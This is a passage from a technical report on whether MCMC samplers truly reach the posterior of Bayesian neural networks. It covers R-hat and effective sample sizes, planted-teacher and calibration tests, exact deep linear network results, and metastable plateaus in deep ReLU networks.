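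*Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the choice can matter. The prior on its networks gives each weight a positive probability of being exactly zero. The paper's ZigZag sampler moves every weight in a straight line at constant speed and reverses individual weights at random times. The reversal rates make the posterior the path's long-run distribution. In the "sticky" version, a weight that reaches zero stays there for a random time. A second sampler, Boomerang, moves along ellipses around the center of a Gaussian approximation to the posterior.

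They tested convergence on the Boston Housing dataset, where the task is to predict house prices. They trained four networks from different random initial weights, reaching different local modes, and started one chain of each sampler from each network. They monitored the test error and the logarithm of the noise level, a parameter that the chains sampled along with the weights. These are the results for a network with three hidden layers of 50 units and 5,852 parameters. The percentages give the prior probability that a weight is not zero.

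| Sampler | R-hat, noise level | R-hat, test error | Effective sample size, noise level | Effective sample size, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUTS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,624 | 3,478 |
| ZigZag | 1.03 | 1.01 | 173 | 547 |
| Sticky ZigZag, 30% | 1.04 | 1.04 | 67 | 191 |
| Sticky ZigZag, 10% | 1.03 | 1.01 | 109 | 294 |
| Boomerang | 1.63 | 1.73 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Sticky Boomerang, 30% | 1.70 | 2.03 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
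| Sticky Boomerang, 10% | 1.79 | 2.00 | 5.9 | 5.4 |

The ZigZag chains moved from different starting points to similar values, and they would count as converged under the old R-hat limit of 1.1. But their effective sample sizes for the noise level were only about 70 to 170, out of 16,000 samples. Arnstad and colleagues require an R-hat of at most 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400, so they do not claim full convergence.

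An R-hat of 1.04 is no evidence that the chains disagree, because chance alone would produce about that value here. With an effective sample size of 67, each half-chain has roughly eight effective samples, for which the formula gives an expected R-hat of 1.06. However, a small real disagreement would be undetectable with so few samples. To reach 400 effective samples, the slowest ZigZag chains would have to run about six times as long, or 60 million gradient evaluations each.

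The Boomerang chains stayed close to the trained networks from which they started. Their effective sample sizes of 5 to 7 are close to the number of chains, as expected for chains stuck in separate regions. Arnstad and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian approximation. When a trained network overfits, it underestimates the noise, which makes the approximation too narrow and confines the sampler to small orbits.

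The benchmark results would not have made this obvious. In separate runs with one chain per data split, the ordinary Boomerang had an average test error of 2.75, close to 2.73 for NUTS. But its predictive intervals were too narrow. Intervals meant to contain 90 percent of the test prices contained only 82 percent, compared with 89 percent for NUTS. If all four chains in the convergence test had started from the same trained network, they could all have stayed near it and given an R-hat close to 1.

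In a smaller network with 752 parameters, one sticky Boomerang run had an R-hat of 1.00 and an effective sample size of 2,151 for the test error, but an R-hat of 1.04 and an effective sample size of 62 for the noise level. Someone monitoring only the test error would have considered the run fully converged. The slowly mixing noise level may have little effect on the average prediction, but it directly affects the width of the predictive intervals.

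### Regions that no chain has visited

More chains and better-chosen observables make a diagnostic more likely to reveal a failure. They cannot prove equilibration, because every diagnostic in this section uses only states that the chains have visited.

Two posteriors can be identical, up to a constant factor, in a region $A$ and on the barrier around it, even if the first has almost all of its probability in $A$ and the second has 99 percent of its probability beyond the barrier. The samplers described earlier use only density ratios and gradients at the points they reach, so a chain that starts in $A$ moves identically for both posteriors until it crosses the barrier. If no chain crosses, the trace plot, the blocking curve and R-hat are also the same for both, although the average from $A$ is nearly right for the first posterior and may be badly wrong for the second.

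If a chain in $A$ has a one-in-a-billion chance of crossing at each step, there is a 2 percent chance that either of two 10-million-step chains will cross. If neither does, all the diagnostics can still be perfect. A seven-layer run by Baglioni and colleagues looked equilibrated by the blocking method but later jumped to a different state. They could recognise this only because the run was long enough to include the jump.

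Different starting points help if some of them lead to the other region. If a fifth of random starts lead there, the chance that every chain misses it is 64 percent with two chains, 41 percent with four and about 1 percent with twenty. But a region can hold most of the posterior probability and still be almost impossible to reach from random weights, as in Bandeira and colleagues' examples. Detecting such a region requires information from outside the chains, such as a set of weights already known to be a sample from the posterior.

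## Whether agreement in outputs shows that the right posterior was reached

Izmailov and colleagues' HMC chains agreed on about 91 percent of the class probabilities for CIFAR-10 and 98 percent for IMDB, but clearly disagreed on some of the weights. Critics see this disagreement as a sign that the chains missed the true posterior, while defenders expect it from any network whose hidden units can be reordered without changing its outputs. The samples alone are not enough to decide between these views, so better evidence comes from problems where the correct answer, or at least one correct sample, is known in advance.

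### The objection about basin weights

Lucius Bushnaq makes the critics' case in a LessWrong post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*. He argues that a network's architecture allows exponentially more weight settings to produce simple functions than complicated ones. The posterior should therefore favour large basins, which are regions of weight space where very many settings fit the data, and networks from these basins should generalise well. Chains can agree in their outputs even if they all spend too much time in small basins. Bushnaq thinks this happened in the HMC study and cites the high R-hat values for some weights as evidence.

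Izmailov and colleagues report that HMC did better than ordinary training on normal test data but poorly on corrupted images, so his other evidence, that HMC averages generalised worse than ordinarily trained networks, is only partly right. Even a real shortfall would not settle whether HMC had reached the right posterior, since a faithful posterior average does not always predict best.

Frequent jumps between basins would help the chains sample them in the right proportions, though Bushnaq suggests that the chains jump too quickly. Suppose one basin holds 90 percent of the posterior and another holds 10 percent. By detailed balance, a chain in the small basin is nine times as likely to leave at any step as a chain in the large one. A chain that jumps often therefore soon spends about 90 percent of its time in the large basin. The proportions go wrong when jumps are rare, as with the pooled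 chains described earlier, and chains with similar starting points can then share the same error.

### Why the weights can disagree anyway

In *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a thread on the forum for the statistical software Stan, one participant questioned whether R-hat is reliable at all for networks of this size. Another thought the limit of 1.1 was too loose. This participant considered a few high R-hat values normal with more than 100,000 quantities and short chains, but thought the overall distribution still suggested non-convergence.

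Symmetry explains at least part of the high R-hat values for weights. Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023), in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, note that swaps between hidden units can push these values far above 1 even after equilibration. Suppose a weight's average differs between hidden units with a standard deviation of 1, and each weight fluctuates by only 0.1 within a chain. If two chains have their units in different orders, R-hat is typically about $\sqrt{1+1/0.01}\approx 10$. If the averages differ by only 0.3 and the fluctuations are 1, R-hat is about 1.04. R-hat is therefore very high for weights with distinct roles and near 1 for weights that behave much as they do under the prior. The HMC study found a similar mixture.

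Matthew Hoffman, one of the study's authors, replied in the Stan thread that randomly swapping hidden units would be a valid extra move for the sampler and would make R-hat for the weights look good. But the move would leave every prediction unchanged, so it would not correct how the basins were weighted. He acknowledged that symmetry may not explain everything, since the chains agreed on almost all predictions but not all. He was not sure that anyone had obtained an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite network, though he found HMC "a lot less hopeless" than he had expected.

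A high R-hat for a weight could mean that two chains are in symmetric copies of one basin or in basins where the network computes different functions. A low R-hat for an output does not show how much of the posterior each basin holds. Neither Bushnaq nor the HMC study measured the sizes of the basins.

### A planted teacher

For artificial data one can get an exact posterior sample almost for free. The experimenter chooses training inputs, draws a network's weights $\theta^*$ from the prior, and lets this network generate the labels, adding Gaussian noise of variance $T$. This network is the *planted teacher*. The probability of a particular teacher and set of labels $y$ can be written in two ways:

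$$p_0(\theta^*)\,p(y\mid\theta^*) = p(y)\,p(\theta^*\mid y).$$

The left side describes what the experimenter did. The right side describes drawing the labels first and then drawing weights from the posterior given those labels. Both procedures produce each pair of weights and labels with the same probability, so given the labels, the teacher's weights are an exact sample from the posterior.

Suppose the prior contains only two networks, A and B, which are equally likely. A outputs 0, B outputs 1, and labels have Gaussian noise with variance 0.25. For a label of 0.8, Bayes' rule gives B a posterior probability of 77 percent. This means that if we repeatedly draw a teacher network from the prior and generate a label from it, B will be the teacher in about 77 percent of the cases where the label is close to 0.8.

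This bears on the objection about basin weights, because a basin with 90 percent of the posterior contains the teacher 90 percent of the time, even if no chain from random weights could find it. Piccioli and colleagues therefore run one chain from the teacher and another from an ordinary starting point. They wait until an observable settles in the first chain and then see when the second reaches the same level, and if it never does, the second chain has not equilibrated.

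Agreement on one dataset could be luck, because the teacher may happen to lie in a region that ordinary chains can reach. Agreement on several datasets is less likely to be luck. If ordinary chains reach regions holding only 74 percent of the posterior probability on average, the chance that ten teachers all lie in those regions is about 5 percent. The test can still miss a basin that holds very little of the probability, but such a basin usually has little effect on the averages.

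The choice of observable needs some care. Piccioli and colleagues measure test error against the teacher's own noiseless outputs, so the teacher has zero error, whereas a typical posterior sample has some. The test error of the chain started from the teacher therefore rises before it levels off. A quantity that does not refer to the teacher, such as the size of the weights, should be at its normal level from the start.

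### How the samplers did

Piccioli and colleagues also changed the model to make it easier to sample. They add a little Gaussian noise before and after every activation function:

$$z^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)}x^{(\ell-1)} + \text{noise}, \qquad x^{(\ell)} = \sigma(z^{(\ell)}) + \text{noise}.$$

The chain then samples the values $z$ and $x$ for every training example along with the weights. This allows Gibbs sampling, which updates one group of variables at a time by drawing it from its exact distribution given the others. Given the other variables, a layer's weights follow a Gaussian, as in linear regression, and so does $x$. Each $z$ has a one-dimensional conditional distribution that is easy to sample for ReLU.

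The Gibbs sampler rejects no proposals and has no step size to tune, but it needs a lot of memory. For a network with 12 hidden units trained on 60,000 MNIST digits, it must store about two million extra values, while the network has fewer than 10,000 weights and biases.

The first experiment compared ways of detecting equilibration. The network had 50 inputs, 10 hidden ReLU units and 521 parameters, and the training set had 2,084 examples. A Gibbs chain started with all variables at zero took about 100,000 steps to reach the same test error as a chain started from the teacher. R-hat for the outputs of these two chains settled near 1 earlier, at about 60,000 steps. By a third check, whether the average gradient of the log posterior is zero, the chain would have appeared equilibrated after only 20 steps.

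Two chains started from random weights got stuck at a test error of about 0.001, much higher than that of the chain started from the teacher. R-hat between them, which Piccioli and colleagues averaged over the test set, fell close to 1 and stayed there, so the usual comparison of chains would have suggested that they had converged. There was a weak sign of the problem, because the distribution of R-hat lay further above 1 for the stuck chains than for the pair that did equilibrate, and Piccioli and colleagues did not apply a limit as strict as 1.01.

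They then compared samplers on 72 datasets with the same architecture, giving each run five and a half hours. HMC and MALA started from very small random weights, which helped them equilibrate, and the Gibbs sampler started from zero. As the noise level fell, every method equilibrated on fewer datasets. Gibbs sampling succeeded most often over most of the range. At noise levels that gave similar test errors in the two models, the average times for successful runs were:

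| Sampler | Model | Time to equilibrate |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | Standard | 130 seconds |
| MALA | Standard | 2,700 seconds |
| Gibbs | Noise in every layer | 3,200 seconds |
| HMC | Noise in every layer | 12,500 seconds |

HMC on the standard model was by far the fastest when it worked, but it equilibrated about 20 percent less often than Gibbs sampling. The table leaves out the failures, which favors any method that succeeds only on the easier datasets. Piccioli and colleagues also generated the labels for this comparison without noise so that all methods could use the same data. This made the teacher only approximately a posterior sample, though they saw no noticeable effect on the test.

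These small networks have four training examples per parameter, so the data nearly determine the teacher's function and a chain has to find it. The deep networks earlier in the report have hundreds of weights per example and many more ways to fit the labels. Hoffman expects small networks to be harder to sample for this reason. The failures show that chains can agree and be wrong, but we cannot infer from them how often this happens in large networks.

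### From planted labels to real ones

The planted-teacher test does not work on real labels, because it needs a known posterior sample and nobody has one for them. On MNIST, Piccioli and colleagues could only check whether the test error had become stationary, and the stuck chains would have passed that check.

The test can still use real inputs. For one of the five-layer runs by Baglioni and colleagues, one could keep the 500 photographs and the temperature, draw a teacher from the same prior, and replace only the labels with ones the teacher generates. If ordinary chains failed to match the chain started at the teacher, there would be good reason to distrust the sampler on similar real problems.

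Success would be less conclusive. If we average over many planted datasets, the posterior samples have exactly the prior distribution:

$$\int p(\theta\mid y)\,p(y)\,dy = p_0(\theta).$$

Planted problems are therefore typical of the prior, but real labels need not be. Real labels can pull the posterior into regions that are very unlikely under the prior, as happens at a substantial load. A sampler might work on the planted labels and still get stuck on the real ones.

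### Repeating the test over many datasets

*Simulation-based calibration* also uses planted teachers but does not start any chain from them. For each of many artificial datasets, one runs the sampler from its usual starting point and keeps, say, 99 nearly independent samples. One then counts how many have a smaller value of some observable than the teacher does. If the sampler is correct, the teacher and the 99 samples are 100 draws from the same posterior, so every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely.

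Suppose the true posterior of an output is Gaussian and the sampler gives it half the correct standard deviation. The teacher then falls in the outermost 10 percent of ranks about 41 percent of the time. A few dozen datasets are enough to reveal an error this large. Detecting smaller errors takes many more datasets, which is a serious obstacle for deep networks. At 20 hours per run, 100 datasets take 2,000 hours.

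The method also cannot detect, from network outputs alone, a sampler that ignores the labels and draws from the prior, because the teacher came from the prior too. It is therefore important to include observables that depend on the labels, such as the training loss. With 500 examples and $T=0.01$, the teacher's loss is close to $500\times0.01/2 = 2.5$, while networks drawn from the prior would typically have losses in the hundreds.

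Like the planted-teacher test, this checks the sampler on artificial labels only.

### Bounding the error from both sides

Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, use a planted teacher to put a number on the sampler's error. Their method moves gradually from the prior to the posterior through the distributions

$$p_\beta(\theta)\propto p_0(\theta)\,e^{-\beta E(\theta)/T},$$

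with $\beta$ rising from 0 to 1. At each stage, MCMC steps move the weights towards the current distribution. The losses along the way give an estimate of $Z$, the constant that normalises the posterior.

If $\beta$ rises too quickly, the weights lag behind and their losses are too high, so the estimate of $\ln Z$ is usually too low. The chance that it exceeds the true value by more than 5 is below $e^{-5}$, or 0.7 percent. If the process runs backwards from the teacher, the weights start with a low loss and lag behind as $\beta$ falls, so the estimate is usually too high.

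The average gap between the two estimates is an upper bound on the Jeffreys divergence between the forward samples and the posterior. This divergence is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions, so it increases when the samples miss a likely region or fall in an unlikely one. An average gap of 0.04 would guarantee that no probability is off by more than 10 percentage points.

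One of their examples closely resembles the basin problem. A $7\times7$ grid has four regions separated by a barrier, and one region holds 87 percent of the probability. With 100 intermediate distributions, the forward samples had a divergence of 1.65 from the target. Giving all four regions equal weight would produce a divergence of about 1.9, so the samples reflected little of the regions' true probabilities. In a more accurate run, the true divergence was 1.085 and the bound was 1.184. The bound can be much looser when sampling is easy. In another example, it was 0.07 when the true divergence was 0.005, though it still correctly indicated a small error.

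Swapping hidden units in a neural network would not harm the method, because the forward runs start from the prior, which treats all symmetric copies alike. But the divergence covers every weight, so a large gap could come from directions that hardly affect the outputs. The method also tests samplers that move gradually from the prior to the posterior, rather than an ordinary chain that runs at one temperature. Grosse and colleagues give examples with regression and matrix factorization models, not neural networks.

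Grosse and colleagues do propose a way to connect the results to real data. They estimate the model's general settings, such as the noise level, from the real dataset and simulate data with those settings. The two-sided bound applies to the simulated data. They then run the forward process on both datasets with increasing numbers of steps and check that the estimates of $\ln Z$ level off at a similar rate. The estimates leveled off at similar rates for a regression on real health data. Grosse and colleagues call this comparison heuristic and would prefer a stronger one.

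### Deep linear networks

Some networks have exact answers for real labels too. A deep network without activation functions can only compute linear functions of its input, but its weights still multiply one another across layers. As in nonlinear networks, the posterior over the weights is therefore not Gaussian and many settings of the weights are equivalent, but the posterior over the outputs is much simpler.

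Consider a network with one output, $L$ hidden layers of width $N$ and prior variance 1. Multiplying its layers together gives a single vector of coefficients for the input. Under the prior, this vector is Gaussian apart from a random overall scale, so the output has the form

$$f(x)=\sqrt{Q}\;g(x),\qquad Q=q_1q_2\cdots q_L,$$

where $g$ is the linear Gaussian process of the infinite-width limit. Each $q_\ell$ is the average of the squares of $N$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. For five hidden layers of 200 units, $Q$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.23.

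For each $Q$, ordinary Bayesian linear regression gives the exact average output and test error. The remaining step is to average these over $Q$, weighting each value of $Q$ by how well it explains the labels. This replaces an integral over more than 160,000 weights with an integral over one number, which a computer can evaluate to high precision.

Li and Sompolinsky derived this kind of result differently in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020), by integrating out the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. When the amount of data and the width are both large and their ratio, the load, is fixed, this leaves an equation for a single number. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) gives exact formulas for finite networks in terms of Meijer G-functions, but only for noiseless labels, which correspond to zero temperature.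 A sampler cannot run at exactly zero temperature, but the one-dimensional integral above also works at positive temperatures. According to Baglioni and colleagues, later work extended the exact results to several outputs and to convolutional layers.

The formulas hold for any inputs and labels, so one can test a sampler on the actual photographs and their labels. A wrong average would mean that the code has a mistake, the step size is too large or the run is too short. The sampler could also be having trouble with the large differences in curvature that arise when layers multiply.

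Passing this test is much weaker evidence about ReLU networks. The test uses the real data but replaces the nonlinear network with a linear one. For a given $Q$, the posterior over linear functions is a single Gaussian, so it lacks the separate basins with different functions that Bushnaq worries about.

### Sampling around a known solution

*From Global to Local*, by Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland, uses deep linear networks for a different test. It starts each chain at a solution and checks whether the sampler correctly measures the volume of good weights nearby. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights near the solution whose average loss on new data is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\epsilon$, and apart from logarithmic factors,

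$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*. For one weight with loss $w^2$, the region where the loss is below $\epsilon$ has a width proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. With loss $w^4$, the region is wider, with a width proportional to $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=1/4$. A minimum in $d$ dimensions has $\lambda=d/2$ if the loss is quadratic in every direction, and a smaller $\lambda$ if the loss barely changes along many directions.

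A sampler can estimate $\lambda$ from how far the loss rises above its value at the solution. In this report's notation the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\langle E\rangle-E(\theta_{\text{solution}})}{T}.$$

For the one-weight examples, the exact values are $1/2$ and $1/4$. The true values are also known for deep linear networks, so estimates can be checked against them in networks with up to about 100 million parameters. The benchmark tests five minibatch samplers, each with one chain and a penalty that keeps the chain near the solution.

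Every sampler gave nearly unbiased estimates at some step size, but with plain SGLD, many runs diverged at the step sizes that gave the right average. Two versions that adapt the step size to each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Rensmeyer and Niggemann found that adaptive samplers can be biased even with tiny steps, but these results suggest that a sampler with some theoretical bias may still do better in practice than an unstable one.

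SGLD gave values that were too low at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at less degenerate ones, where the adaptive samplers gave values that were too high but varied less. A step size that works at one solution may therefore give misleading results at another.

Ordinary nonlinear networks have no known exact answer to check estimates against. *From Global to Local* also tests attention heads in a small language model, but there it can only compare how stable the estimates are. One of the adaptive samplers failed visibly when the steps were too large, whereas SGLD could return plausible but wrong values. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) instead uses MALA as a reference. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, SGLD and MALA gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster. This agreement supports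 using minibatches around a known solution, but MALA does not provide an exact answer.

Local volume estimates are of little use in the argument about basins, because small errors in them become enormous errors in posterior mass. With $n$ examples and equal loss, the mass of a region scales roughly as $n^{-\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ is 1,000 and the estimate is off by 1 percent, then with 500 examples the mass is wrong by a factor of $500^{10}$, or about $10^{27}$. The benchmark can help someone tune a local sampler, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a chain has found the right basins.

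### Comparison with an approximate theory

Baglioni and colleagues compare their chains with a theory for deep nonlinear networks on real data. In the infinite-width limit, a fixed kernel describes how strongly the outputs for any two inputs vary together under the prior, but in a finite network this kernel fluctuates with the weights. The theory assumes that the fluctuations act much as they do in a deep linear network, so the kernel for the outputs is $K = Q\,\Theta$, where $\Theta$ is the infinite-width kernel and $Q=q_1q_2\cdots q_L$ as before. This is exact for linear networks with one output and an approximation for other networks.

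The training data then determine $Q$. For large networks, the theory chooses the values $q_\ell$ that minimise

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(q_\ell-\ln q_\ell)+\frac{\alpha}{P}\ln\det\!\Big(I+\frac{K}{T}\Big)+\frac{\alpha}{P}\,y^{\top}(T I+K)^{-1}y .$$

The first term is smallest when every $q_\ell$ is 1, the typical value under the prior. The second penalises a kernel that allows large outputs, and the third penalises one that makes the observed labels unlikely. Ordinary Gaussian process formulas then give the mean and variance of each output from the resulting $Q$.

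A simple case shows how the load enters. Take one hidden layer, a very low temperature and an infinite-width kernel equal to the identity matrix. Let the squared labels average 4, where the prior would expect 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q^2-(1-\alpha)\,q-4\alpha=0 .$$

| Load $\alpha$ | Scale factor $q$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 |

At zero load, the kernel cannot adapt to the large labels. As the load rises, the data move the scale further from its prior value.

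The theory computes $Q$ from the kernel and the labels, so nothing in it is fitted to the sampled networks. It explained 95 to 99 percent of the finite-width effect. This agreement is good, but less exact than the percentages may suggest, because they are shares of the squared gaps between the samples and the infinite-width formula. If 5 percent of the squared gap remains, the typical remaining error is $\sqrt{0.05}$, or 22 percent, of the typical gap. If 1 percent remains, the error is 10 percent of the gap.

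Agreement between the theory and the chains is valuable evidence because the two could easily have gone wrong in different ways. Different samplers may all get stuck behind the same barrier, whereas the theoretical calculation does not involve moving through weight space. Baglioni and colleagues also checked the theory's main assumption by measuring how $Q$ is distributed under the prior, which does not require posterior samples. The match was close for Erf networks. The deviations were larger for ReLU networks and generally grew with depth.

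The comparison works with real images and labels, and it extends to harder tasks. For ten classes of clothing, the single factor $Q$ becomes a symmetric $10\times10$ matrix with 55 independent entries. For networks of width 250 with up to five hidden layers, the predicted test error stayed within 5 percent of the sampled test error. When the networks classified the images instead, the theory correctly predicted that greater depth would raise training accuracy but slightly lower test accuracy.

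For a single output at zero temperature, $Q$ cancels from the mean prediction and affects only the variance, so agreement in the mean is weak evidence that the theory has the right value of $Q$. The variance is a better test, and so is the test error, which depends on the variance.

Agreement in outputs also doesn't imply agreement in the hidden layers. In one experiment, Baglioni and colleagues scaled down the network's output, which forces the hidden layers to adapt more strongly to the labels. The last hidden layer clearly separated the two classes of photographs. The theory's kernel lacked this structure because it was only a rescaled version of the prior's kernel, but it still predicted the test error well. These results are consistent because the theory describes the network's outputs, not each layer's activations. Checking what the hidden layers have learned would require a different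 reference.

If the chains and the theory disagree, either could be wrong. On artificial Gaussian data at a load of 2.5, the gap between them grew gradually with depth, and Baglioni and colleagues suspect that errors in the approximation build up from layer to layer. Agreement does not guarantee that the chains have reached the right posterior, since in some deep ReLU networks the theory matched a plateau that the chains later left.

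## What happens when depth and load are both large

Baglioni and colleagues saw the plateau that agreed with the theory in one set of experiments. They sampled ReLU networks that tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10, at a temperature of 0.01 and a load of 2.5 (for example, 500 photographs at a width of 200). With up to five hidden layers, the chains settled quickly and the errors changed smoothly with depth. With six or more, the chains settled for a long time at the errors this trend would suggest, then dropped to lower training and test errors.

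Physicists call a state like this plateau metastable, meaning that a chain stays in it so long that it looks equilibrated but will eventually leave. Baglioni and colleagues know of no mechanism in earlier work that would explain this plateau.

### The plateau and the drop

LMC, MALA and pCN could stay on the plateau for millions of updates. NUTS left it after a few hundred iterations, but each iteration took about 1,000 gradient evaluations, for a total of several hundred thousand. On the plateau, the pull towards lower loss and the random noise balance each other, as they would in equilibrium.

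| | On the plateau | After the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test error | Continue the trend from shallower networks | Clearly lower |
| Blocking estimate of the error | Levels off | Levels off |
| Agreement among the four samplers | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement with the approximate theory | Close | Lost |

The theory predicts a smooth curve as depth increases, with no sign of a second state, so its agreement with the plateau did not show that the sampler had reached equilibrium. A smooth trend across depths did not show this either, because the plateau values fitted the trend and the later values departed from it.

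Baglioni and colleagues repeated the comparison with wider networks and more photographs at the same load. The drop became more pronounced, whereas an artefact of small networks should have faded. Because all of these runs used the same load, they do not show how the threshold depends on it. The product of depth and load was 12.5 for the deepest networks without a drop and 15 for the shallowest with one, but the data do not show that the product determines whether a drop occurs.

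### Why the later state is only the presumed equilibrium

The chains moved from the plateau to the lower state and never returned. By detailed balance, the average stay is longer in the state with more posterior mass. Suppose a chain leaves the plateau after 2 million steps and then spends 8 million in the lower state. If stays there also lasted 2 million steps on average, the chance of no return would be $e^{-4}$, or about 2 percent. Five such runs without a return would imply, with 95 percent confidence, an average stay there above 13 million steps. The lower state would then have at least about seven times the mass of the plateau.

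That is good evidence that the plateau is not the equilibrium, but it does not rule out a third state that no chain has reached. Baglioni and colleagues therefore call the later state the "putative" equilibrium.

A lower loss does not by itself prove that a region has more posterior mass. If the total loss falls by 0.1 at $T = 0.01$, the better fit multiplies the posterior density, relative to the prior, by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. But a plateau with a million times the prior volume would still have more posterior mass. The chains' movement in only one direction is better evidence, because it depends on both fit and volume.

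Two competing states would also explain why the drop is more pronounced in larger networks. Suppose the logarithm of the lower state's mass relative to the other's is $-0.01N$ with five layers and $+0.01N$ with six, where $N$ is the width. Going from five layers to six would then raise the lower state's share of the posterior from 27 to 73 percent at a width of 100, and from 2 to 98 percent at a width of 400.

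### How long an escape can take

Let $m$ be an observable that distinguishes the two states, such as the training error. In a large network at fixed load, one would expect its posterior density to have the form

$$p(m) \propto e^{-N\varphi(m)},$$

where $\varphi$ combines the misfit to the data with the volume of weight space that gives the value $m$. Physicists call this a free energy, here per unit of width. The factor $N$ appears because the loss is a sum over $P = \alpha N$ examples. The approximate theory has the same structure, with $N$ in the exponent of the probability for the kernel's scale.

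A metastable state is a local minimum of $\varphi$. To leave it, a chain that moves in small steps must pass through values of $m$ with much lower probability. If the barrier is higher than the minimum by $c$, the average escape time is roughly

$$t_{\text{escape}} \approx t_0\, e^{cN},$$

where $t_0$ is the time between attempts. For $c = 0.05$, the exponential is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, at a width of 200, and $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, at a width of 400. If an attempt takes 100 steps, the narrower network escapes after about 2 million steps and the wider one after about 50 billion. Doubling the width turns a plateau that a patient researcher would notice into one that nobody would ever see end.

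These values of $c$ and $t_0$ are illustrative. The wider networks in the experiments also showed a drop, so they must have left the plateau, and the barrier cannot have grown very fast over the sizes tested.

There may also be no barrier, and a chain could instead drift slowly through a nearly flat region until it finds a steeper path. Escape times would help distinguish these explanations. If a barrier makes escape a rare random event, the waiting times across repeated runs should have a standard deviation about equal to their mean, whereas with slow drift the runs should all take a similar time. The distinction matters because drift may slow only moderately as networks grow.

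When a barrier keeps the chain on the plateau, the time it has already spent there doesn't help predict how soon it will leave. Baglioni and colleagues warn that "exponentially long timescales can be hidden behind apparently flat histories."

### Why independent chains share the plateau

R-hat can reveal separate states only if different chains visit them. Two networks with 200,000 randomly drawn weights each have hardly any values in common, but their averages over the hidden units are similar, and those averages largely determine how a network responds to its inputs. Both networks also fit the data badly at first, and the same gradients pull them towards the first region that fits reasonably well. Different random seeds therefore give very different weights but not the widely spread starting points that R-hat requires.

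The two stuck chains that Piccioli and colleagues found also agreed with each other, and a chain started from the planted teacher revealed that they were stuck. This check can't be run for the photographs of cars and planes because there is no planted teacher.

Even after both chains have left the plateau, R-hat can look acceptable if it is computed with the plateau samples included. Suppose the test error averages 0.30 on the plateau and 0.20 after the drop, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each state. One chain leaves after 20 percent of the run and the other after 40 percent. Their averages over the whole run are 0.22 and 0.24, and R-hat is about 1.05. Splitting each chain in half raises R-hat to about 1.53, because the plateau falls entirely in the first halves.

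The R-hat that Baglioni and colleagues report for a seven-layer run covers the whole history, so it does not measure how well the chains agreed during the plateau alone. They also calculated it from the network's outputs, which stayed similar on individual test images after the drop. The training and test errors are better for detecting this transition.

### Colder posteriors

A lower temperature makes any barrier in the loss harder to cross. If the loss is 0.2 higher at the top of the barrier than at the bottom, cooling the posterior from $T = 0.1$ to 0.01 multiplies the escape time by $e^{18}$, or about 66 million. Barriers that come from a narrow passage rather than a high loss depend much less on temperature.

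Cold posteriors often predict better than the ordinary posterior. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, raised the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power $1/T$. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, temperatures below 0.1 gave clearly better accuracy and likelihood than the ordinary posterior at $T = 1$, and the advantage persisted down to $T = 0.0001$. In fully connected networks, the best temperature fell as they added layers or units, so someone who wants good predictions has a strong incentive to sample cold posteriors of deep networks.

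Wenzel and colleagues wanted to know whether poor sampling could explain the effect, and introduced two temperature checks for minibatch samplers. Their sampler gives each weight a momentum, whose distribution at a given temperature is exactly known, so they can compare it with the momenta in the run. The other check uses the weights. If the target density is proportional to $e^{-U/T}$, integration by parts gives

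$$\Big\langle \theta_i\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial\theta_i}\Big\rangle = T$$

for every weight $\theta_i$. A sampler that runs too hot because of batch noise or large steps should violate this. With step sizes that rise and fall in cycles and a separate scaling for each layer, their runs passed both checks.

These checks help detect errors in the simulation, but they would not detect a plateau. The integration by parts works almost as well inside a single region if the density at the region's boundary is small. A chain that has settled in a metastable state therefore has the right momenta and the right average of $\theta_i\,\partial U/\partial\theta_i$, even if another state has nearly all of the posterior mass.

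Wenzel and colleagues also compared their sampler with HMC on ReLU networks that had one to three layers of ten units. They generated the data from the prior, so $T = 1$ should predict best on average, and both methods agreed with this and with each other. They conclude that minibatch samplers are accurate enough to approximate the posteriors of deep networks well. The evidence supports this with respect to errors from minibatches and step sizes, but it is much weaker on whether the samplers equilibrate in deep, cold posteriors, because the networks in the comparison were small and two samplers can agree while stuck in the same metastable state.

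### Networks that do not learn the teacher's features

For some artificial problems, theory can predict both states and which one dominates. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that learn from a planted teacher of the same architecture. It uses far more data than the experiments with photographs, because the number of examples grows as the square of the number of inputs $d$, in proportion to the number of weights. A network with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units has 20,000 weights between them, and one of the paper's settings calls for 120,000 examples, which is a load of 1,200.

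The theory contains two main kinds of state. In the *unspecialized* state, the sampled network imitates the simplest part of the teacher's function, but its hidden units do not resemble the teacher's. For tanh this part is linear, and for ReLU it also includes a quadratic term. In the *specialized* state, each hidden unit aligns with one of the teacher's, up to reordering, and the test error is lower. One can measure this with the overlap

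$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} W_{ij}W^{*}_{ij},$$

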